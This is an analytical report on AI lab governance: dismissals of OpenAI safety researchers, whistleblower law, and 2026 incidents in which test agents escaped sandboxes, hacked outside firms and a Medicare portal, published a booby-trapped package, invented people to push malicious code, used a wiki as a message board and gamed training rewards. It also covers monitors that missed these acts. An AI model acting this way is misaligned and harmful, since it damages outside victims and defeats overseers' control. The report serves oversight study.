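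OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that June that he had received a formal warning for taking the memo to the board, and that the company later told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. He said the supposed leak was a planning document on safety that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive.

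OpenAI told The New York Times the following month that Aschenbrenner's concerns had not led to his departure. It also said that it had dealt with the 2023 intrusion, and told the board about it, before he joined. Aschenbrenner says a serious security incident happened a few weeks after he wrote the memo. If both mean the same intrusion, they disagree about whether his warning came before it.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, finds it credible that the leak was a pretext, as Aschenbrenner claims. His claim is at least specific, and OpenAI has not published its evidence for the leak. But even if the leak was a pretext, OpenAI may have had motives other than the memo, and it is hard to separate the memo from the quarrel over Altman's leadership. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had reportedly helped to force Altman out in November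 2023. Aschenbrenner also appears not to have signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

His case also shows why staff take a risk when they warn the board. Directors will usually ask management about the warning, and managers then know that somebody bypassed them. OpenAI's board could act on such a warning, but it depended on management for most of what it knew about daily security.

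### A recorder in an executive conference room

On 13 October 2026 the US Justice Department announced that federal agents had arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national then working as an OpenAI engineer. Prosecutors charged him with installing a hidden audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he also used an AI tool meant for employees to look up documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and about which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. He was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. His lawyers did not respond to Reuters, and no court has yet decided the case.

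Several former employees told Reuters that they were not surprised, but this is weak evidence because it is easy to be unsurprised after the fact. They had complained about code and research notes, and there is no public sign that anyone had warned about this engineer or about listening devices. The alleged searches fit the complaints better, because they suggest that an engineer could still look up a lot about executives' plans. OpenAI can point out that it found the recorder.

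### Which warnings came true?

The table compares the main warnings with what happened later. One entry is the hurried testing of GPT-4 Omni in 2024. OpenAI's leaders went ahead with the launch despite employees' concerns about the time frame, according to the Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). OpenAI said it had not cut corners.

| Warning | When, and who heard it | Later event | Match |
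|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI monitors its newest models poorly in tests | Months before July 2026; top executives | Agents attacked Hugging Face from tests that the monitors did not cover | Close |
| Too many people can read code and research notes | From before late 2022; top leaders and the board | A hacker read company-wide Slack channels in 2023; Hacktron reached the shared code in July 2026 | Close, though Hacktron reported what it found |
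| China could infiltrate OpenAI and study its technology | 2023; later shared with some board members | Prosecutors charged an engineer over a hidden recorder in October 2026 | Loose: an alleged insider, but Saudi contacts and no known theft of model technology |
| Staff change sandboxes without security checks | Unclear whether leaders heard it before July 2026 | Agents escaped from a sandbox | Partial: the sources feared outside attackers |
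| OpenAI is hurrying the safety tests of GPT-4 Omni | 2024; company leaders | None known | None |
| New model designs could hide a model's reasoning | Summer 2026; colleagues, a senior executive and a board member | None known | Too early to tell |

The close matches are less damning than they look, because reporters, like accident investigators, start from what went wrong and so had most reason to look for these warnings. A large company receives far more warnings than it can act on, and some of them contradict each other. If executives receive 50 warnings a year and set aside 40 at random, about four in five of the incidents that somebody predicted will follow an ignored warning. Finding one is therefore little evidence of how well the executives choose.

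The GPT-4 Omni case helps explain how executives might discount such warnings in good faith. Staff objected to hurried tests in 2024, the company released the model anyway, and no one has traced a disaster to those tests. An executive who remembered this would have had some reason to discount a similar complaint in 2026. Vaughan found the same pattern at NASA. But past experience is a poor reason to discount a warning if the models have become more dangerous since.

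This argument gives leaders a better excuse for overlooking a single complaint than for overlooking one that several people made over several years. It also depends on the assumption that acting on a warning always means stopping work. The executives could have let the tests continue and asked someone to extend the monitors to cover them, or to sample the agents' reasoning once a day. OpenAI extended its monitoring quickly after July, which suggests it could have done at least some of this earlier, though perhaps with less time for other work.

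### The dismissals of October 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which Balesni had also worked on. Wang had co-led the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

Balesni, Korbak and Wang could not decide how OpenAI built its models, but all three had tried to influence it. Balesni and Korbak feared that new designs would let models reason at length without writing down their steps, leaving monitors little to read. Balesni and colleagues wrote a proposal for companies to agree not to pursue such designs, and Balesni discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. Korbak objected internally that METR would not get enough access. Wang had signed a public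 call to slow AI development.

*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story republished by the Hindustan Times, reconstructs how OpenAI came to dismiss three researchers. On 1 September, an article in The Information claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began a leak inquiry, and its security investigators asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The investigators found that some of the three had used disappearing messages on Signal in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. OpenAI dismissed all three about a week later, in simultaneous meetings.

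The researchers replied in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, denied leaking to The Information and pointed out that the article had damaged their own efforts to win agreement between companies. Each described a different case:

- Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI was still writing its rules for the investigation while he did it. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he added that the company gave him its reason only verbally and without details.
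- Balesni said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material. He told the Journal that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt.
- Wang said that OpenAI had cited her access to an executive's e-mail. She had once needed it for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.

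Greenblatt also denied being the source of any leak of confidential information.

OpenAI said that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that it had found a significant breach of trust beyond what their letter covered. In the same statement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. The company told NPR that the researchers had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. It told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

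Outsiders cannot settle this without the evidence from OpenAI's inquiry. OpenAI tolerates a good deal of open dissent. By the researchers' count, 394 of its employees signed the petition to slow AI development, and it evidently did not dismiss them all. But its explanation of Wang's case is hard to follow, because it told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself. The researchers may also have broken a rule that managers would have forgiven in a less troublesome colleague, in which case each side could believe its own account.

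The effect on other staff depends more on what they can see than on what OpenAI intended. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organisations and to raise safety concerns. He has an interest in the dispute, but the fear would be understandable. Staff know that three vocal colleagues lost their jobs but have not seen the evidence against them, so they cannot easily tell what could get them dismissed too. The letter asked OpenAI to explain how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and a clear rule would help even if the dismissals were justified.

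A security team protects the company's secrets, so it may see an employee who takes a warning outside the company as a leak. Giving the security team more authority should make warnings more effective if the team gains the power to stop a dangerous test, but it could make warnings rarer if the team gains the power to search the phones of people who complain about one.

In their letter of 29 October, the House Democrats asked OpenAI to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information, and to explain what the three dismissed researchers had shared and why it was grounds for dismissal. They wanted answers by 13 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, on 16 November. This eased the researchers' fear that OpenAI would use their dismissals to break with METR. But another of the four,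 Apollo Research, said it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Employees who bring Apollo a warning therefore cannot count on it to inform the public.

### What the law protects

SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, has prohibited retaliation for some warnings since January 2026. It gives the strongest protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, these incidents include theft of model weights that causes harm, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring.

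A covered employee may report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

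The employee needs reasonable cause to believe this and must report it to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem, according to the statute's text on FindLaw. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to the person who used it, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any accused in the report. This gives ordinary staff a route to the board that does not pass through their managers. The decision rules in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework do not offer such a route.

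An older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to a government agency or a superior. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that this protection now covers reports of SB 53 breaches, such as a large developer's failure to follow its own published safety framework. Employees with no safety duties are therefore protected when they report such a failure, even if they cannot show that 50 people might die.

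LawAI also found several gaps in SB 53's protections. Contractors have no protection, although developers often use them to test models. It is unclear how many security staff count as covered employees, and a court may have to decide. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliation, which is trivial for a developer with more than $500 million in revenue. An employee may use the anonymous channel in good faith, but if the company identifies them, they will need to meet the stricter "reasonable cause" standard to claim protection.

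A lawsuit by the employee threatens the developer more than the fine does. The employee has to show that a protected report was a contributing factor in the dismissal. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate reasons. This test suits disputes with mixed motives, because the employee does not have to prove that the warning was the only reason. A judge can also order temporary relief and must consider the effect on colleagues who might otherwise stay silent.

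It would still not cover every warning described here. The two employees who e-mailed executives about monitoring used a channel that SB 53 protects, if the executives had authority over them. They might struggle to show that poor monitoring posed a danger on the scale the law requires, but their case could be stronger if it broke a commitment in OpenAI's published framework. SB 53 does not protect disclosures to journalists or outside safety organisations, so it would not cover the employees' conversations with The New York Times or Korbak and Balesni's messages to Greenblatt. Balesni's talks with a board member and a senior executive seem closer to what the law protects, provided that he was warning of a danger it recognises.

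New York's law protects workers, including contractors, who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, with no threshold of 50 deaths. The European Union's whistleblower directive also covers contractors, as well as relatives who could suffer retaliation. It can protect someone who goes to the press if the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent.

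US federal law offers a narrower route through the Securities and Exchange Commission, which bars companies from obstructing people who want to report possible breaches of securities law. In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers told the commission that the company had illegally imposed restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements, the Press Herald reported. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left that year, said he had given up equity to remain free to criticise the company. Senators also asked OpenAI that July whether employees had raised concerns about its cybersecurity practices, according to the Office of Senator Schatz's *Letter to OpenAI*.

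## Did developers with other arrangements catch their incidents earlier?

Anthropic, Google and Meta divide decisions about their models differently from OpenAI, but as far as the public record shows, none of them noticed its own agents breaking into outside systems until after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026. Anthropic then searched its old test records and found three break-ins. Google's and Meta's cases became known through Irregular, the outside firm that had run their tests. A government body, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), detected an incident fastest that summer, in about three days.

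### How long the incidents went unnoticed

The table lists the incidents by the date they happened. The delay is the time from that date until the developer, or the organisation testing its model, noticed the incident, often well before the public found out.

| Developer and target | Event | Noticed | Who noticed | Delay | What they stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, fourth case | January 2026 | August | Anthropic staff collecting transcripts for METR | About 7 months | No new halt reported |
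| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | Anthropic, in a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Up to 3 months | All cyber evaluations |
| Google, three companies | May | Late July | Irregular, which told Google | 2–3 months | Irregular's affected test |
| Meta, an outside service | Not disclosed | Late July | Irregular, which told Meta | Unknown | Irregular's affected test |
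| OpenAI, a website | Not disclosed | By 29 July | Irregular, which told OpenAI | Unknown | Irregular's affected test |
| OpenAI, a German wiki | By June | Not disclosed | The wiki's moderators, then apparently OpenAI | Unknown | The agents' activity, apparently |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | OpenAI's security team, reviewing old runs | Up to 8 weeks | No run reported; Australia took the portal offline |
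| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI's security tool | 8 days | ExploitGym runs |
| AISI, testing Anthropic's and OpenAI's models | 25–28 July | 28 July | AISI's security team | Up to 3 days | All related evaluations |
| OpenAI, an outside chatbot | 20 September | 20 September | OpenAI's monitoring | Minutes, according to California | The training run, about two hours later |
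| OpenAI, New South Wales government | About 1 October | Within 48 hours | OpenAI's monitoring | Under 2 days | Not disclosed |

The known delays shrink from seven months at the top of the table to eight days in the Hugging Face row. This isn't a sign of progress, because most of the searches began at about the same time, so an incident from April had been in the records longer than one from June. Anthropic started its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure. OpenAI found the Medicare access while reviewing old runs because of the Hugging Face incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

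The four developers' discoveries also depended on one another, so they are closer to one observation than to four. Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Irregular told all the affected developers in late July. Google and Meta may well have learned of their cases only because Anthropic had looked for its own.

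The delays cannot show whose governance works best, but they are evidence against the idea that a different formal structure would have been enough to catch the incidents earlier. Anthropic needed its responsible scaling officer's approval for releases, and it still took months to notice that its models had attacked real companies. A lack of visibility therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as a lack of authority.

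The incidents also differ in kind. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face by exploiting unknown flaws, the models in Irregular's tests used a connection that someone had left open, and AISI had allowed internet access on purpose. A company that is good at noticing one kind of incident might be bad at noticing another.

OpenAI has the most rows, partly because it has searched for and disclosed so much. It told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide, and it was spending over $500,000 a day to have AI models review about 50 petabytes of records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Older cases kept turning up. In September, OpenAI announced that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways (Associated Press' *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government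 Websites* (2026)). In October, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported four further cases, including two that OpenAI rated critical but did not discover or disclose until months afterwards.

Even this list is incomplete. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times but had reported only 27 cases publicly by 16 November. OpenAI also acknowledged only in September, after a news report, that agents had used a German wiki as a message board (Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026)). The wiki's moderators had begun deleting the agents' pages in June. According to Fortune (2026), the activity stopped abruptly after visits from people or systems linked to OpenAI, which researchers took as a sign that staff had found out and shut the agents down. If so,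 OpenAI may have caught this case fairly early.

### Who was watching Irregular's tests?

Irregular builds simulated company networks and tests developers' unreleased models in them. In the tests that went wrong, a model had to break into a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to Anthropic's instructions, the machines had no internet access, but they were online. One fictional company shared its name with a real website, which models from several developers attacked.

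Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what followed:

- Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from the real company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of its data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped package in PyPI, the public store for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. One of them belonged to a security company, whose systems the model then entered with stolen credentials.
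- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped when it realised that the company was real.

Google's Gemini guessed a password at a company with the same name as its fictional target. In two other cases it searched the web for the target's name, found other companies' credentials in public repositories and used them, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Google said the model stopped by itself each time. Meta gave fewer details in its 6 August statement. One of its models had exploited a vulnerability in an outside service (CTV News), and Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* adds that Meta learned of this from Irregular.

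Anthropic and Irregular could both see at least some of the records. Anthropic held the transcripts of its models' work, and it admitted that either company could have read the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. It had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find incidents this rare. The three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, so a random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of them.

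Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives another reason why nobody noticed. The trouble occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps. Ordinary monitoring tools also flag attacks, which the models were supposed to carry out. OpenAI's on-call staff faced a similar problem on 27 June. But a monitor can detect that a supposedly sealed machine has contacted the internet without judging whether an attack is legitimate. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Semafor that preventing this is a matter of "basic control measures" (Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026)).

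The check would have been simple only if both companies had agreed on which machines should be sealed. Irregular considers internet access essential for some realistic tests, and Anthropic blamed the open connection on a misunderstanding between the two companies. Irregular now plans to document each test's set-up with its customers. It is still unclear whose job it was to read the network logs. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic this in August and again on 2 September, complaining that its first reply had not addressed the question.

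Either company could evidently halt a test. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations four days before it told Irregular why, so it did not need the contractor's agreement, and Irregular disabled the faulty test itself. They would also have had time to step in, because the runs behind Anthropic's incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. However, neither company noticed a reason to stop the runs for months.

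It is unknown whether Irregular had a duty to stop a run and call the developer when something looked wrong. Irregular usually delivers results within 48 to 72 hours, so its staff had some reason not to pause over an oddity. OpenAI (2026) promised in August to review how it agrees on monitoring and stop conditions with outside testers and to make escalation clearer, which suggests that the existing rules were vague.

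Irregular also knew before the public did how many developers the flaw had affected. In early August it refused to say whether any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had been involved, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. It had already told Google, which confirmed its case on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal reported it. Google said it had not needed to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended. That overstates how well the checks worked, since the model entered three companies' systems before it stopped.

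Irregular said it had timed its account to let its customers speak first, which is reasonable for a contractor. But the account gave little detail. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that it had no dates, no named people responsible for the fixes and nothing an outsider could check (The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*).

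### What Anthropic stopped, and what it had already changed

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all cyber evaluations that day, after finding signs of internet access but before identifying the break-ins. It acted on a suspicion, which OpenAI's on-call staff did not do in June. But Anthropic had just read about Hugging Face, and OpenAI's staff had no such example.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that the pauses ended at different times. Internal cyber evaluations restarted after a brief pause, with a new classifier that blocks an attempt to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. Tests by outside firms stayed on hold until Anthropic had set conditions for them. By default, the test environment must have no internet access, and testers must verify this before every evaluation. They must also confirm that the task is solvable,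 state which targets are off limits, and run a monitor that ends the exercise if the model goes out of bounds. Because the monitor acts before a person would, it largely removes the question of who may stop a contractor's run.

For several weeks, Anthropic also paused its higher-risk environments for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. Most had resumed by the end of August, but some still needed a manual review and others needed a better classifier.

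The same post describes a much larger reorganisation, in which Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It began in early April, so it was not a response to the July discoveries. The transfer of engineers that one of Reuters' sources described at OpenAI came in August, after the damage. Anthropic's security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, and it directed an effort that took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. Some researchers also moved to security and safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Teams could return to their usual work only after satisfying strict criteria, which most had met by early summer.

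Few security teams have that much influence. Anthropic has not explained who approved the transfers, and top executives very likely had to agree, but a team that can interrupt research when there has been no public incident has much more than an advisory role. Even so, Anthropic conceded that the effort had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Its models were attacking outside companies during those same months. The team had mainly used its influence to protect Anthropic's own systems, model weights and customer data, and the effort did not cover the danger that a contractor's test posed to outsiders.

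Anthropic did act on some early warnings. In February it noticed that Mythos Preview, then in training, was gaming its rewards, for example by writing notes to an imaginary reviewer. It discarded three days of training and changed the tasks. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could get by cheating.

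Comparing these responses with the missed break-ins is more useful than comparing Anthropic with OpenAI, because the company and its leaders were the same in both cases. Anthropic accepted significant delays over misbehaviour in training, which it had spent more than a year building tools to detect. It had built much less to monitor its evaluations, where it missed every break-in. The comparison is limited because Anthropic chose which examples to publish, and because cheating on a training task is less serious than hacking a company. Even in training, human reviewers sometimes dismissed flagged environments as false alarms, so flawed ones stayed in use for longer. Anthropic suspects that imperfect quality control of this kind contributed to the incidents.

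Anthropic's first account of the incidents was also incomplete. Its July search had missed a set of transcripts, and in August staff found the January case among them. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It also withdrew part of its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude seemed to believe its targets were simulated. Anthropic later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed, and that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion.

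This bias could also cause a monitor to miss a warning. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the three main incidents, those that block actions live caught the behaviour reliably. But the monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led them to classify its actions as having no real consequences. This result is also a reason for caution about OpenAI's claim of a day's warning before the Hugging Face breach, because that claim relies on monitoring its models' reasoning.

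### Why AISI noticed sooner

AISI tests developers' models for the British government. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The staff running the evaluation started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. They found the agent had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to press for the code's approval. They stopped all related evaluations within an hour of the alert and cut off internal access to the most capable models.

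In this case the security team saw the signal, the people who understood the test interpreted it, and the stop followed quickly. AISI's *Incident Report* does not attribute the quick stop to a particular decision right, and AISI had some advantages. Agents went out of bounds in 10 of its 122 runs of the challenge, which are far easier to find than six bad runs among 141,006. AISI also had no model to release, so it had less to lose by stopping than a developer would.

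Luck probably helped as well. AISI had allowed internet access, so an agent using an ordinary connection might not have stood out. AISI acknowledged that general security monitoring had detected the traffic after the fact, and that monitoring built for the evaluation could have blocked the behaviour sooner. The agents had been active since 25 July, and one of the project's maintainers had refused to accept the code before AISI knew about the incident.

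### The Medicare portal and the delay after discovery

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, but the company did not tell Australia until 10 September. It then e-mailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency noticed the e-mail almost 36 hours later, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

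Missing visibility can explain the eight weeks before discovery but not the four weeks after it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also said staff had contacted their technical counterparts because they saw the breach as a technical matter, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. It is not public whether the security team could have notified Australia without permission, or whether it asked to.

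The time between discovery and notification is better for comparing developers than the time to discovery, because it does not depend on when the searches began. Anthropic began trying to notify its three victims three days after identifying the incidents, and reached two of them. OpenAI took about four weeks to give notice of the Medicare incident, although it had contacted Hugging Face within a day or so of finding its credentials. OpenAI was working through billions of old runs by August, which may excuse some of the delay. But the portal still had the flaw the agent had used, and an outside attacker could have found it in the meantime.

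Developers cannot rely on victims to raise the alarm. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, and Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without OpenAI's e-mail. Hugging Face, which detected its intruders, seems to be the exception.

Kwon said that OpenAI now notifies those affected even before it fully understands an incident, and that an alarm sounds if a model in training uses the internet in a way it should not. He credited this monitoring for OpenAI's warning to the New South Wales government, sent within 48 hours of another hack shortly before the hearing.

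Even when a developer detects an incident quickly, someone may still have to decide to stop it. According to California's complaint, as described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, an OpenAI agent in a training run escaped its sandbox on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. The complaint alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that nothing stopped the run automatically and it continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened. If these unproven claims are accurate, OpenAI was much quicker than in July but still missed the 30-minute limit in its new rule for the most severe alerts. The reviewers may have seen the alert late, struggled to interpret it, or waited for someone's permission.

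## Who should be able to stop a run, and on what evidence?

An on-call responder who receives an alert like the one on 20 September risks either interrupting an expensive run for nothing or letting a real incident continue. A short pause usually does far less harm than an incident, so the responder should be able to order one alone and on fairly weak evidence. Stopping a run for weeks does much more harm than a short pause, so it makes sense to leave that decision to senior people who have had time to collect better evidence. OpenAI's rules since August 2026 roughly follow this division, although the company has rarely named the people responsible for its longer pauses.

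### When a pause is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that a run will cause an incident if it continues, L the cost of that incident, and C the cost of stopping the run. Continuing has an expected cost of p × L, so stopping is worthwhile when p × L is greater than C. The threshold, p*, is the probability at which the two are equal:

p* = C / L

Suppose a pause costs $2 million and an incident would cost $200 million (both figures are invented). The threshold for stopping the run is then a 1% chance of an incident. A responder who is 98% sure that an alert is harmless should still stop the run, because the remaining 2% is twice the threshold.

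The 1% threshold assumes that stopping the run prevents all the damage. If agents have already copied passwords to an outside server, stopping them might prevent only half of it, and the threshold would double to 2%. The cost of a pause also depends on its length. If the first hour costs only $20,000, an hour's pause is worth ordering even when the probability of damage is one in 10,000, provided that the damage would otherwise happen within that hour. It is therefore usually better to pause before investigating.

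Few people on call could tell a 0.5% probability from a 2% one, but a company can do the calculation beforehand and use it to list observable signs that each justify a pause on their own, such as a supposedly isolated machine contacting the internet.

### How blame raises the threshold

Responders also consider how a decision will affect them personally. Suppose a responder feels the full cost of a delay, because researchers complain the same day, but only a tenth of the cost of an incident, because several people could have caught it. That responder's threshold for stopping a run is $2 million divided by $20 million, or 10%. If the responder feels only a hundredth of the cost of an incident, the threshold is 100%, and they would stop the run only if they were certain an incident would occur. A responder whom managers blame for every delay but never for a missed incident has no incentive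 to stop a run.

A company can have the same bias when the damage falls on outsiders, as it did on Hugging Face. If a developer expects to bear only $20 million of a $200 million loss, its threshold for stopping a run rises to 10%. An employee who feels a tenth of the developer's share would then need to be certain before stopping it.

Moving the decision to the security team may reverse the bias. Managers tend to blame security staff for breaches but not for late releases, so security staff may stop runs that ought to continue. A company could reduce both biases by promising not to penalise good-faith pauses and by reviewing the alerts that staff did not act on as well as those they did. The MERIT researchers did much the same kind of review with hospital records.

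### OpenAI's 30-minute rules

In the monitoring system OpenAI described in August, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it generates. They pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the sequence of events. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern.

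OpenAI's safety, security and research teams are paged at any hour about likely violations of a critical security boundary. They may end the experiment, and OpenAI expects them to pause it unless they can conclusively rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. In August this monitoring was required for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, if the model was at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After 7 August it also covered every other use of Astra with tools.

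The 30-minute rule moves the burden of proof from whoever wants to stop a run to whoever wants to continue it. If the 27 June alert had been severe enough for a page under this rule, the on-call staff who advised letting the run continue would have had to show that the alert was false. That would have been difficult because the agents had in fact scanned the network.

How far the burden moves depends on how responders interpret "conclusively", which OpenAI has not quantified. If they take it to mean 99% sure, the rule matches the 1% threshold in the illustration, but if they take it to mean "probably", they could let a run continue with a 40% chance of an incident.

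OpenAI's rules are also unclear about whether any one of the three teams can pause a run over the others' objections or all three must agree, which would give the researchers who own the run a veto. The first reading seems more likely, because OpenAI says the "paged responders" can end an experiment and doesn't mention a vote, but an on-call security engineer would want this in writing.

Agents can also do a lot in half an hour. According to the timeline in OpenAI's technical report, agents uploaded a malicious file to Hugging Face at 04:35 UTC on 11 July, received confidential data at 04:38 and posted working credentials to their message board at 05:04. Responders paged at the time of the upload would have had until 05:05, a minute after the credentials were posted, to rule out a false alarm. The notification goal could add another half hour before that period began. The rule would therefore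 help most with early signs of trouble, which are also the hardest to interpret.

### What OpenAI promised in August and what it has delivered

Some of the measures in OpenAI's August report were already in force, and others were only planned. The table compares their status in August with what OpenAI had disclosed by the end of November.

| Measure | August 2026 | By the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
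| Paging at any hour, with the option to end an experiment | In force | In use; a responder was reviewing the 20 September alert within minutes |
| A pause unless staff can rule out a real problem in 30 minutes | In force, as an expectation | In doubt for 20 September, if California's account is right |
| Monitoring of all work in which models use tools | Partly in force | Covers frontier reinforcement learning and evaluations, and all internal deployments with tools |
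| Escalation triggers ranked by severity | In development | No public list known |
| "Decision rights for misalignment incidents" | Promised | Partly: proposed vetoes over training runs; no public rule known on who approves a restart |
| Automatic termination if nobody answers a page | In development | Part of guidelines that OpenAI was putting into practice in late September |
| A company-wide tool for halting work | In development | Delivered, as the "Control Room" |

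The Control Room is the clearest thing OpenAI has delivered. OpenAI disclosed in November that this system stops a research workload from getting further model outputs within 35 seconds of a stop order. It is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a research project has no off switch of its own. In July, OpenAI thought it had shut down a whole family of models, then found another version six days later. The Control Room still needs a person or an automatic rule to give the order.

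OpenAI has made less visible progress on decision rights. The framework it published on 16 September mainly concerns disclosure, but it does settle who decides whether strange behaviour deserves attention. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, researchers report misalignment incidents to senior safety and alignment leaders, who choose whether to investigate further. The Columbia board wanted to take that kind of decision away from managers with a launch date to meet. OpenAI's security team has no obvious part in it.

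The escape on 20 September gives some idea of how the new rules worked in practice. OpenAI's monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and someone was investigating it three minutes later, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. California alleges that the run nevertheless continued for about two hours. If both accounts are accurate, most of the delay came after the investigation began, while the responder was still working out what had happened, waiting for permission, or struggling to shut the run down. The Control Room would help only with the shutdown, and it is unclear whether it existed by then.

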